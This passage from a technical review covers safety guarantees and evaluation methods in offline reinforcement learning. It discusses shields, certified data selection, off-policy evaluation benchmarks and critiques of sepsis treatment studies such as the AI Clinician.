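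For each action, the shield calculates the chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state. It uses the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and assumes that every later action is the safest available. The shield permits the action if the result is above 1 − θ, where θ is the user's risk threshold. With a probability that the user chooses (90% in the experiments), the actual chance is at least 1 − θ for every permitted action.

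The intervals need a lot of data. In an 8 × 8 grid with four actions and three possible outcomes for each, an interval of ±10 percentage points requires about 480 records of each action in each square. With fewer records, a state may have no action that passes. The program then permits the action that comes closest to passing and any others nearly as good, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee also covers one action at a time and ignores risks the policy has already taken. A policy that seeks reward may not follow a risky action with the safest ones. Suppose θ is 20% and the policy makes five successive choices that each carry an immediate risk of just under 20%, although a completely safe route is available after each one. The shield permits all five, but the chance of avoiding harm across all five is about a third.

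Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to the baseline-copying algorithm of Laroche and colleagues and to a second method that penalises uncertainty. They also removed the forbidden actions from the baseline, so the original baseline didn't have to be safe. They ran each method 1,000 times on four simulated tasks, the largest a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states. With small datasets, the shielded versions generally earned more reward, on average and in their ten worst runs. In Pac-Man, the average reward of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size.

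Some of this advantage may come from the extra information the shield receives about unsafe states and possible moves. Shielded policies sometimes stayed safe but failed to complete the task. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, for example, those trained on little data avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. In some tasks the shielded baseline got worse with more data, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the same threshold.

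### Checking the training data

A user who cannot mark every unsafe state may still recognise a dangerous run when watching one. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses such judgements to select safe examples for a policy to copy. A labeller first picks the safer clip from each of a set of pairs of short clips. A network trained on these comparisons then scores whole trajectories for safety. Next, the labeller marks 200 randomly chosen trajectories as within or over a safety budget, such as a maximum number of collisions.

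The method tests the top 15% of trajectories first. About 30 of the 200 labelled ones fall in this group, and the group passes if no more than about four of them are over budget. The method then tries larger groups until one fails, and a policy learns by copying the last group that passed. With the paper's settings, the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a group in which more than 25% of trajectories are over budget. If the first group fails, the method returns a cautious selection labelled as uncertified.

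The resulting policies stayed within the budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but the method issued a certificate on only four. A policy trained on every trajectory stayed within the budget on two of the 15. A different learning method had gone almost 50% over budget on two navigation tasks. When it was retrained on certified selections from the four tasks, it stayed within the budget in all 36 runs.

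The certificate covers only the data, and a policy that imitates the data poorly can still exceed the cost budget. In the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were over budget, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. A certificate is also weak evidence when certificates are rare. In the Ant task, fewer than 1% of the calibration samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. The 10% limit still held because, like δ in the earlier tests, it is a share of all attempts. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated certification rate with each certificate. Their experiments used the simulator's own costs instead of human judgements, so they don't show how well human labellers would do.

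### Approve, reject or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar limit when approving a finished policy for an industrial plant. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the operating conditions specified by the plant's operator. The method searches a simulator for conditions in which the policy fails, and a network uses the results to predict how risky the policy is. The method derives a safety margin for this prediction from about 500 other policies whose failure rates have already been measured in the simulator.

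If the prediction plus the margin is at most 5%, the system approves the policy. If the prediction alone is above 5%, the system rejects it. Otherwise the system abstains and a conventional controller runs the plant. The probability that a policy is both unsafe and approved is then at most 10%, under four assumptions:

- The new policy is interchangeable with the calibration policies, as if all had come from the same pool.
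- The conditions used for calibration are separate from those used to find failures and train the network.
- The network stays fixed once calibration begins.
- The acceptable failure rate is below 50%.

An operator who trains 20 policies and submits the best one breaks the first assumption. The 10% limit can also be weak, because a system that approved every policy would satisfy it if fewer than 10% of the policies in the pool were unsafe.

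The measured results are stronger than the guarantee. Across a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant, 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of 14 alternatives. The system reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. Without the option to abstain, the error rate rose to 16.4%. It also rose when the plant's conditions no longer matched the specification, reaching 7.2% after a 10% shift and 19.4% after a 30% shift. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%.

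Jang and colleagues rely on a simulator that can test hundreds of policies under chosen conditions. A hospital with only past records cannot run such tests, but it could use the same three-way decision with a doctor as the fallback.

### Average limits and individual cases

Conformal policy control limits harm on average over both patients and possible calibration sets. On the ward with 20 strong-drug patients, the rate of kidney damage averaged 2.8% over calibration sets. But in the 12% of calibration sets where none of the 20 had kidney damage, the method would give the strong drug to about half of future patients, and 5.7% of all patients would have kidney damage. A Seldonian test limits how often this can happen, but it rejects more policies. Prinster and colleagues don't consider either kind of guarantee better in every case. An average limit seems reasonable when a company makes many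 small decisions and can correct its mistakes. A single hospital gets only one calibration set, so it has more reason to want a limit that holds with high probability.

Neither version protects each patient. A policy that damages the kidneys of 2.8% of patients overall might harm 28% of the patients in a group that makes up one tenth of the total, and nobody else. The hospital could calibrate a separate cap for each known risk group, but every group would need enough records of its own. Haroon and Fleming leave the same gap in their simulated tasks by calling a policy safe if its average cost is within the budget. They put the chance of a single run of their policies going over budget at 22.4% across all 15 tasks.

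For a robot near a cliff, even one violation may be too many, so *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) tries to enforce a limit in every state. The method uses recorded runs to learn a safety score for each state, which is the lower of the state's own distance from danger and the score of the next state. A filter then changes each proposed action as little as possible while preventing the score from falling too fast. In simulation, this led to substantially fewer violations than earlier methods. But the formal guarantee covers only one step and assumes the learned score has no error, which no finite dataset can ensure. The filter also needs a model of the robot's motion while the policy runs. A guarantee for every case is worth more than a guarantee on average if its assumptions hold, but those assumptions are much harder to check from records.

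### When no safe policy exists

If current care damages the kidneys of 8% of patients, a ward with a 3% limit has no safe policy to start from. Under conformal policy control, even the smallest cap would usually fail, and the ward would return to current care, which also breaks the limit. Prinster and colleagues note that almost any existing policy can serve as the safe one if the tolerance is looser. With the limit α set to 8%, the ward could still look for shorter stays without making kidney damage much more common, but it would give up on reducing the damage to 3%.

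A shield needs a safe action in every state and enough records to identify that action, but it doesn't need a safe baseline. On two of Haroon and Fleming's tasks, a policy that copied only trajectories within the budget still exceeded it. Their method correctly certified no data for those tasks, which left the user without a safe policy.

A fallback may not be safe either. Jang and colleagues hand control to a cautious conventional controller when their system abstains, but a controller of the same type had an 11.2% failure rate in their comparison. Operators should therefore test the fallback under the same conditions as the learned policy. If neither is acceptable, a plant may have to slow down or stop. A hospital ward can't stop treating its patients, so it would have to look for a better treatment under close supervision, starting with a few patients.

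## Experiments where the true result can be checked

A hospital that turns down a learned policy never finds out how its patients would have done under it. A researcher with a simulator can find out, because simulated patients can safely take any treatment. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Run a behaviour policy in the simulator and save the records.
2. Learn one or more policies from those records alone.
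3. If the experiment concerns off-policy evaluation, estimate each policy's value from the records.
4. Run each policy in the simulator, or calculate its value exactly from the simulator's own probabilities, and compare the result with the estimate or the baseline.

Researchers then repeat the experiment with fresh records, because a method can do well on one dataset by luck.

### Four measures

A method's mean performance can hide rare but severe failures. Suppose that on 98 of every 100 datasets a method produces a policy that saves 85% of patients, and on the other two it produces one that saves 20%. Its mean of 83.7% is above a baseline of 80%, but the average of its worst 1% of runs is 20%. A hospital has only one dataset and can't tell which kind it has. An experiment with ten repeats has about an 82% chance of never producing the worse policy.

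For off-policy evaluation, *rank correlation* measures how well the estimates rank a set of policies, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (perfect). *Regret* is the true value of the best policy in the set minus the true value of the policy with the highest estimate. An estimator can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if it ranks the worst of 96 policies first and orders the other 95 perfectly, its rank correlation is 0.94, but its top choice is the worst policy. Researchers also report regret@5, which is the regret of the best policy among the five with the highest estimates. It is zero in this example, but someone still has to choose among the five.

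### Whether caution protects

On their small test problems, Laroche and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times, so the worst 1% consisted of 1,000 runs. One problem was the 25-square grid, where a move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. They compared their baseline-copying algorithm with several others:

| Method | Average over all runs | Worst 1% of runs |
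|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Above the baseline but far from optimal | Very poor, at times even with large datasets |
| Penalty on rarely recorded actions | Among the best | Below the baseline with small datasets |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Cautious with small datasets, slightly better than naive with large ones | Nearly safe |
| Copying the baseline | Close behind the best | Safe, except for slight losses with a low threshold and ten trajectories |
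| Looser copying variant | Among the best | Above the baseline |

The naive learner failed even on large datasets because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice. The penalty method worked only within a narrow range of settings. At a penalty strength of 0.003, it had one of the best averages, but at 0.002 it behaved like the naive learner, and at 0.004 it stayed in the middle of the grid and did not head for the goal.

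When a random policy rather than the baseline produced the records, the naive learner became safe with 100 trajectories. Copying still did better than the other methods, but its theorem doesn't cover this case, and it was no longer completely safe when there were 20 or fewer trajectories and the threshold was ten or less.

The value of caution also depended on how good the baseline was. Laroche and colleagues generated random problems with 50 states and varied the baseline's value between that of a random policy and that of the best policy. With a baseline a tenth of the way up this range, the naive learner and the penalty method did best, on average and in their worst runs, while the copying algorithms were too conservative on small datasets. With a baseline nine tenths of the way up, only the copying algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. They were safe only in the sense of their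 theorem, which permits a small loss.

A larger test used a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Over 300 runs, a standard network-based learner did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. The copying version beat the baseline's average with a threshold of one record, but needed a threshold of eight to beat it in the worst 10% of runs as well. The record counts were approximate and based on how close two situations were, a measure that suits positions and speeds better than patients.

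Buckman and colleagues instead varied the behaviour policy gradually from random to nearly optimal, in a small grid with 2,000 records and in four miniature Atari games with 500,000 records each. The naive learner did well on random data and poorly on data from a nearly optimal policy, which seldom shows the results of other actions. Imitation showed the opposite pattern. Pessimistic learners mostly did well on both kinds of data, except in Freeway. In a second grid experiment, as the dataset grew from one record to 200,000, the learner that penalised uncertainty approached the best policy, but the one that penalised distance from past behaviour did not.

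These results, from 2019 and 2020, support caution when current practice is good and seldom varies, as is probably the case in most hospital wards. They are also consistent with the theory that a cautious learner misses improvements when current practice is poor. Researchers still use the copying algorithm, for example in the 2026 shielding experiments.

### Whether an estimate can pick a good policy

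In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments. They ran each policy 10,000 times to find its true value and repeated each experiment ten times. No estimator was consistently best. The most successful was a hybrid of doubly robust estimation and fitted Q evaluation, which came within 10% of the best result in 30% of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 23.7%, and the best method based purely on importance weights did so in 4.7%.

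Doubly robust methods often did worse than a plain regression, especially when outcomes were random or the behaviour policy had to be estimated. Long sequences were a serious problem, but so were large differences between the behaviour policy and the policy being evaluated. In one comparison, lengthening the sequence made the error ten times larger, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made it a hundred times larger. In Enduro, an Atari racing game with sequences of 1,000 steps, no regression-based method clearly beat reporting the average reward in the records.

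Choosing between policies doesn't require accurate value estimates, since an estimator that puts every policy 20 points too low still ranks them correctly. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a shared set of tasks that tests both how accurately estimators value policies and how well they rank them. According to Prudencio and colleagues, the candidate policies include snapshots saved at exponentially increasing intervals during training. Fitted Q evaluation gave the most consistent results, while other estimators' success depended more on the task.

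The result may understate how well importance weighting works in applications such as music streaming, where the service can log the behaviour policy's probabilities. DOPE estimates these probabilities from the records, whereas *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true ones and got more accurate estimates from weighted methods.

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test with simulated sepsis patients. The simulator describes a patient by diabetes status and four vital signs, which gives 1,440 possible states. At each step, a policy can give or withhold antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A patient who survives scores 1 and one who dies scores −1. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies on 10,000 patient histories, varying the size of the network,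 the learning rate and the number of training rounds. They then ranked the policies using another 10,000 histories and compared each ranking with the true one, averaging the results over ten repeats:

| Score used for ranking | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model of the patients | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust estimation | 0.64 |
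| The learner's own value estimates | Below 0.3 |

The learner's own estimates did worst because they include the overestimates that fitted Q iteration produces during training. The patient model scored nearly every policy close to zero but ranked the policies fairly well. Doubly robust estimation sometimes chose a policy whose true value was more than 0.5 below the best policy's. On this scale, that is about 25 percentage points lower survival, ignoring discounting.

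All four off-policy estimators nearly always ranked a very good policy in their top five. Tang and Wiens used this to save computing time. Fitted Q evaluation needs 20 rounds of regression for each policy, or 1,920 for all 96, so they used weighted importance sampling to pick 24 policies and ran fitted Q evaluation only on those. The policy they finally chose was about as good as when they ran it on all 96, and sometimes better, except when they had as few as 500 patient histories.

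A correlation of 0.89 is encouraging, but it was measured under favourable conditions. The simulated doctors chose among the eight treatment combinations at random, so the records covered every option. When the validation data came from nearly optimal doctors who rarely tried other treatments, the selected policies were somewhat worse. Smaller validation sets also led to worse choices.

More recent work still finds no estimator that is best everywhere. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies one-off decisions about who should receive a limited resource. On one dataset, importance weighting picked the best policy more often than regression did in all six experimental designs. Averaged over the datasets, the method with the lower regret changed when the number of candidate policies grew from three to seven. Three of the datasets come from randomised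 trials instead of simulations, so their "true" rankings are noisy estimates.

### Choosing the settings without the answer

Fitted Q evaluation has its own settings, such as network size and the number of rounds. Tang and Wiens found that ten or more rounds gave stable results, but they could see this only because they knew each policy's true value. Voloshin and colleagues likewise point out that off-policy evaluation has no equivalent of a game score for tuning an estimator.

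A hospital needs an estimator to choose the settings of its learning algorithm, but it also has to choose the estimator's settings, so the problem is circular. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask of the estimators, "who tunes their hyperparameters?" Importance sampling largely avoids the problem because it has few settings, but it is unreliable over long sequences.

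Holding back some records doesn't solve the problem by itself. The obvious test of a value function compares its value for one step with the reward plus its value for the next step, and averages the squared differences. This test can give a wrong function a better score than the true one. Suppose 100 patients received treatment X, and by the next day half had improved and half had got worse. Another 100 received treatment Y, and all got worse. Everyone who improved survived, and everyone who got worse died.

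| | True values | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|
| Survival after treatment X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Survival after treatment Y | 0 | 0.25 |
| Survival if improved the next day | 1 | 0.75 |
| Survival if worse the next day | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sum of squared differences | 25 | 18.75 |

The wrong function has the lower squared error even though it predicts 25% survival on Y, where nobody survived. The true function has a higher error because each patient on X moves from a value of 0.5 to either 1 or 0, and squaring counts this unavoidable change as an error. More records would not help. In this example, counting the deaths on Y would reveal the mistake, but when a policy makes many later decisions that differ from the doctors' choices, there may be no patients whose treatment matched the policy.

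Liu, Zhao and colleagues propose a test called LSTD-Tournament. It multiplies each of a candidate function's differences, unsquared, by the value that a competing function gives to the same record, then averages the results. It does this for every competitor, and the candidate's score is the largest average, ignoring sign. The test selects the candidate with the lowest score. In the example, the true function's differences of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, so it scores zero, while the wrong function scores above zero.

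One study tested LSTD-Tournament on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It used one set of 15 simulators with different gravity and another with different amounts of random noise, and treated some of these in turn as the real world. Each selection method then used 3,200 records from the "real" simulator to choose the simulator that best predicted a policy's performance. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable. Some other methods did better in particular cases but failed badly when a different simulator was treated as the real world. Most methods did worse as the share of records from the policy being evaluated fell, so a better selection rule doesn't make up for poor coverage.

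The guarantee for LSTD-Tournament assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) remove this assumption in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*. Their method multiplies by the differences between candidates and subtracts a penalty, and they prove that its choice is close to the best available candidate even if every candidate is wrong. The method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on Hopper and about as accurate on a second benchmark. They also show that the version of LSTD-Tournament used in the earlier experiments can do poorly if the candidates differ mainly in rare states missing from the held-out records, which might be the states a hospital cares about most.

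The guarantees for better selection rules depend on other assumptions. One version requires a mathematical condition on the process that generated the data, and another requires estimates of how often the new policy would reach each situation. These rules reduce the number of choices a hospital has to make blindly, but they always rely on some assumption that the hospital can't confirm from its records.

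The other option is to collect some live data. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with several policies trained offline under different settings, then uses a limited number of real interactions to choose among them and improve them. It also derives a minimum expected regret that depends on the number of policies and the number of interactions allowed. This approach suits a robot that can fail safely, but in a hospital it would mean testing the policies on patients.

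The same circularity affects how benchmark scores should be read. Laroche and colleagues reported each competing method's results at the best setting they found by running policies in the simulator. That is a fair way to compare algorithms, but a hospital without a simulator would have to guess the setting and might get much worse results.

### A failure that the evaluation missed

The experiments described so far give the learner an accurate record of what happened. But researchers who work with hospital data usually process the records first, often by averaging measurements and doses over four-hour windows, because standard algorithms are designed for decisions at regular intervals. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) tests how this processing affects the learned policy.

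They used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients: 18 for training, six for choosing when to stop training and six for the final test. An existing policy set the rate of an insulin infusion, then had to wait between ten minutes and two hours before it could change the rate. This policy was deliberately imperfect, so that a learner could improve on it. Frost and colleagues prepared its ten million records in four ways:

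- unprocessed, with the true time between decisions;
- interpolated, so that a rate held for an hour counted as six separate ten-minute decisions;
- averaged over two-hour windows;
- averaged over four-hour windows.

They trained policies on each version with conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, another method that keeps a policy close to the data. Each combination had 50 training runs. Policies trained on the unprocessed records clearly beat the original policy. Performance fell with interpolation, fell further with two-hour windows and was worst with four-hour windows.

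Averaging creates treatments that nobody gave. An infusion of 6 units an hour for 20 minutes, followed by nothing for 100 minutes, becomes 1 unit an hour for two hours. The learner then attributes the effect of the short burst to this slow infusion. Averaging can also place an effect before its cause. In one simulated history, a patient ate and then received more insulin, but in the averaged version the insulin came first. Interpolation leaves the doses intact, but the policy learns to choose each rate as if it could change the rate ten minutes later, when it may have to wait two hours.

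Frost and colleagues then used fitted Q evaluation to predict how each policy would perform. The predictions were fairly accurate for the unprocessed and interpolated data. For the averaged data, the predicted results were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the original policy's, but the new policies only matched it or did worse. The evaluation was fitted to the same averaged records as the policy, so it reproduced the same errors about how insulin works. Using the same records for learning and evaluation can't be the whole explanation, because this was also done with the unprocessed records, and those predictions were fairly accurate.

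The learning methods' caution didn't prevent the failure either. Both methods penalise or avoid actions with little support in the data, but after averaging, the data contained many records of treatments that had never been given. A lower confidence bound would have the same weakness, because its calculation assumes the records are correct.

The experiment covers only one type of evaluation. Frost and colleagues didn't test importance sampling, which works poorly when a dose can take any value. The policies trained on unprocessed records also used a learning formula that accounts for the time between decisions, so their advantage comes from both the data and the formula. Real hospital records contain many more measurements, which might make averaging less harmful. Even so, the results show that a good score from fitted Q evaluation doesn't rule out a serious error in data preparation.

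### What a simulator leaves out

Frost and colleagues could detect the error because they could run the policies in the simulator with the original timing. But a simulator contains only the effects its designers put there. If drug C damages the liver and nobody has programmed that effect, C will look harmless in every run.

Most simulators also leave out the problems that make real records misleading. In a typical benchmark, a computer chooses each action based on the recorded state, but Voloshin and colleagues note that human decision-makers may rely on information that isn't recorded. Tang and Wiens add that their simulated patients have no missing or inaccurate measurements, and that a simulator can't show whether researchers have defined sensible actions or starting points for real patients.

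Failure rates don't carry over either. If a method does badly in 1% of runs on a grid, that figure depends on the grid, the baseline and the number of records, all of which are different in a hospital. A success in simulation proves only that the method can work under the simulated conditions, but a failure is still useful because it proves that the method can go wrong even with clean data and no hidden influences.

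A simulator built from detailed medical knowledge deserves more trust than a grid world. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the diabetes simulator in place of animal studies for insulin-dosing algorithms, but developers still have to test those algorithms on people.

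## Studies that learn treatment from hospital records

Researchers have applied offline reinforcement learning to sepsis more than to any other condition. Doctors treat this dangerous reaction to infection with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust the doses over several days. Too much fluid can harm the organs, vasopressors have risks too, and practice varies widely because nobody knows the best balance. Researchers can learn a policy for these decisions from large databases of intensive-care records, but they can't run the policy on those records to see whether it works, as they could in a simulator.

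### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed the policy on 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one US teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals in a second database. They summarised 48 variables for each patient, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm grouped these summaries into 750 states. Each of the 25 actions combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 otherwise.

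With only 750 states, the researchers could use counts to estimate how patients move between states under each action, then compute the best policy for that model. They excluded actions that doctors had rarely taken in a given state. Because the clusters depend on a random starting point, they built 500 models from 80% of the teaching hospital's data. On the other 20%, they estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling, computed a 95% lower bound with the bootstrap, and kept the policy with the highest bound. The highest of 500 bounds has more than a 5% chance of exceeding the policy's true value, because it is likely to be one that came out high by chance, so the test in the second database matters more. In that test, the estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the learned policy. The paper's main claim is that the AI Clinician's treatments are, on average,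 reliably better than those of human clinicians.

A value of 84.5 on this scale implies that at most about 8% of patients die, whereas 16.4% of the patients in the second database died in hospital. If the estimate is correct, changing the doses of two existing treatments would halve deaths from sepsis. According to the same paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis had all failed.

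The learned policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with doctors' 17%. In a second analysis, Komorowski and colleagues compared the doses patients received with the doses the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest when the two matched and rose as the dose received moved further above or below the recommended one.

A harmful rule can produce a similar result. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, receive no vasopressor, and have a 10% death rate. The other 300 are severely ill and receive the drug. Of these, 40% die, but 60% would have died without it. Patients whose treatment matched the rule "never give vasopressors" have a death rate of 10%, compared with 40% for the rest. If the hospital adopted the rule, 60 more patients would die.

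In *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London told the public that the system had analysed the records of 96,000 US patients. Only 13,666 of those admissions were used to train the policy, and the rest were used to select and test it.

### Policies that change with the clustering

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had reported problems with this kind of study a few months earlier. Its co-authors included three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal. The paper uses records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same teaching hospital, with similar states and the same 25 types of action.

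A standard learning algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no very sick patients who had gone untreated, so, as with drug C, there was no evidence to correct an optimistic estimate of how they would do without treatment. The AI Clinician excludes rare actions, which guards against the most extreme form of this mistake.

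A policy can learn the same mistake from records of end-of-life care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often stop vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, not because the patient has improved. The records don't label which reason applied. The share of intensive-care deaths that follow a withdrawal of life support ranges from 0% to 84% between studies, so the problem's size probably depends heavily on the hospital. A standard check of prediction error does not detect the mistake.

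Gottesman and colleagues also tested how much the policy depends on arbitrary choices. They sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. A patient's recommended dose therefore depended largely on the random starting point. The AI Clinician study chose the best of 500 clusterings, which produces a single policy but doesn't explain why the others disagree with it.

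The value estimates were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues split the data at random 50 times, learned a policy from each training set and evaluated it on the matching test set. Estimates from unweighted importance sampling varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to 100. A model fitted to the records estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. With their discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, the value would be only about 50 if every patient survived, so 70 would require no deaths and stays about half as long. A weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the doctors, but this estimator uses the same optimistic model. The apparent advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without the model.

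### The dispute over untreated patients

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) critiqued the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their most serious finding was that, in most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment under weighted importance sampling.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was to be expected. To evaluate a no-drug policy, the estimator discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest patients. In the example with 1,000 patients, it would estimate 90% survival for "never give vasopressors", compared with 81% under the doctors, although the rule would actually lower survival to 75%. They argued that the AI Clinician's estimate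 doesn't have this bias, because a policy biased towards healthy, untreated patients would have recommended no treatment, whereas the AI Clinician gives more vasopressors than doctors do.

The reply explains why the no-drug result is wrong, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician's result is right. The estimate for any policy relies on patients whose treatment happened to match that policy. In the second database, doctors gave close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time and close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time. Even if every fluid match were also a vasopressor match, only about one patient in 1.6 million would match at all 14 decisions in an average-length history if the decisions were independent. Doctors' choices persist from one step to the next, so real matches are more common than that. But they are probably most common among patients with a steady, uneventful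 course, who are more likely to survive under any policy.

The reply also includes two checks of the model. First, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy, and the model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model reproduces ordinary care, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for a policy that departs from ordinary care. Second, in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is useful evidence of coverage, but in the other 237 states, almost a third, doctors had chosen the recommended action at most 5% of the time.

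The reply is stronger on other points. Jeter and colleagues had not reproduced the original system, because they built their own model from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They also presented one patient whose blood pressure stayed very low for more than ten hours while their model recommended questionable doses. A single case can reveal a kind of failure, but not how often the AI Clinician would fail that way. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four-hour steps were coarse and called them an initial compromise. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and said it needed prospective testing.

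### Measurements from after the decision

Four-hour steps create another problem when researchers pair measurements with treatment from the same window. Suppose a row covers 8 a.m. to noon and contains the patient's average blood pressure and the drugs given during those hours. If a researcher treats the blood pressure as the state and the drugs as the action, the policy chooses an 8 a.m. dose using measurements from as late as noon. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, avoid this by pairing the measurements in one window with the treatment in the next.

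The error can reverse what a policy learns. Suppose two groups of patients have a blood pressure of 60 at 8 a.m., which is dangerously low. Doctors give one group a vasopressor at once, and its average pressure for the morning is 75. The other group gets no drug and stays at 60. The misaligned table pairs each treatment with the morning's average, so it shows doctors giving the drug at 75 and withholding it at 60. A policy that copies the doctors from this table will treat patients at 75 and leave those at 60 untreated.

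As with the averaged insulin records, held-out data prepared the same way don't expose the mistake. They also show 75 beside "drug" and 60 beside "no drug", so the program predicts every decision correctly. To find the error, someone has to rebuild the test data using only what was known before each decision, or run the policy on incoming patient data without acting on its advice. The AI Clinician paper acknowledges a milder version of this problem, in which the system used some laboratory values that doctors would not yet have had.

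Even with correct alignment, researchers must choose how long each time step should be. Sun and Tang list 13 sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps, a convention they trace to the AI Clinician. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, translating each policy's actions so they could test it on data with a different step length. Policies with one- and two-hour steps had the best and most stable performance estimates overall, but only with one of the two learning methods they tried.

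Shorter steps also make evaluation harder, because the same 80 hours contain 80 decisions instead of 20 and the weights multiply across all of them. Sun and Tang therefore report the *effective sample size* along with each estimate:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is each patient's importance weight. The effective sample size is n if all n patients have the same weight and 1 if one patient has all the weight. To keep it from falling too low, the evaluation uses a softened policy that follows the learned recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise samples a treatment from an estimate of what the doctors would have done. Over 20 decisions, the softened policy samples from that estimate about twice, so its value differs slightly from that of the policy a hospital would install.

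### A narrower question about vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, designed a study, OVISS, that avoids several of these weaknesses. Doctors treating septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and sometimes add a second one, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established when they should add it. In OVISS, the only decision each hour is whether to start vasopressin. Over 120 hours, a patient can start in any one hour or not at all, which gives 121 possible courses. Choosing among 25 actions at each of 18 four-hour steps gives more than 10²⁵ possible courses.

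The researchers learned their rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They then tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals in three separate datasets. In those datasets, the rule and the doctors differed considerably:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
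| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score at the start (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule in the external data. The result was inconclusive in a smaller set of 628 held-out California patients, where the 95% interval for the difference ran from −48 to 129. Kalimouttou and colleagues also used regression to compare hours when care matched the rule with hours when it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching care was associated with 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when blood lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, were associated with higher odds of death.

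This is better evidence than the AI Clinician's because the study addressed a narrow question, included outside hospitals and used a second method of analysis. But doctors decided who received vasopressin and when, so it was not a trial. A trial would randomly assign patients to be treated by the rule or not, so the groups would tend to be alike even in ways that nobody recorded. The OVISS data don't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and both could affect treatment and survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could itself save lives.

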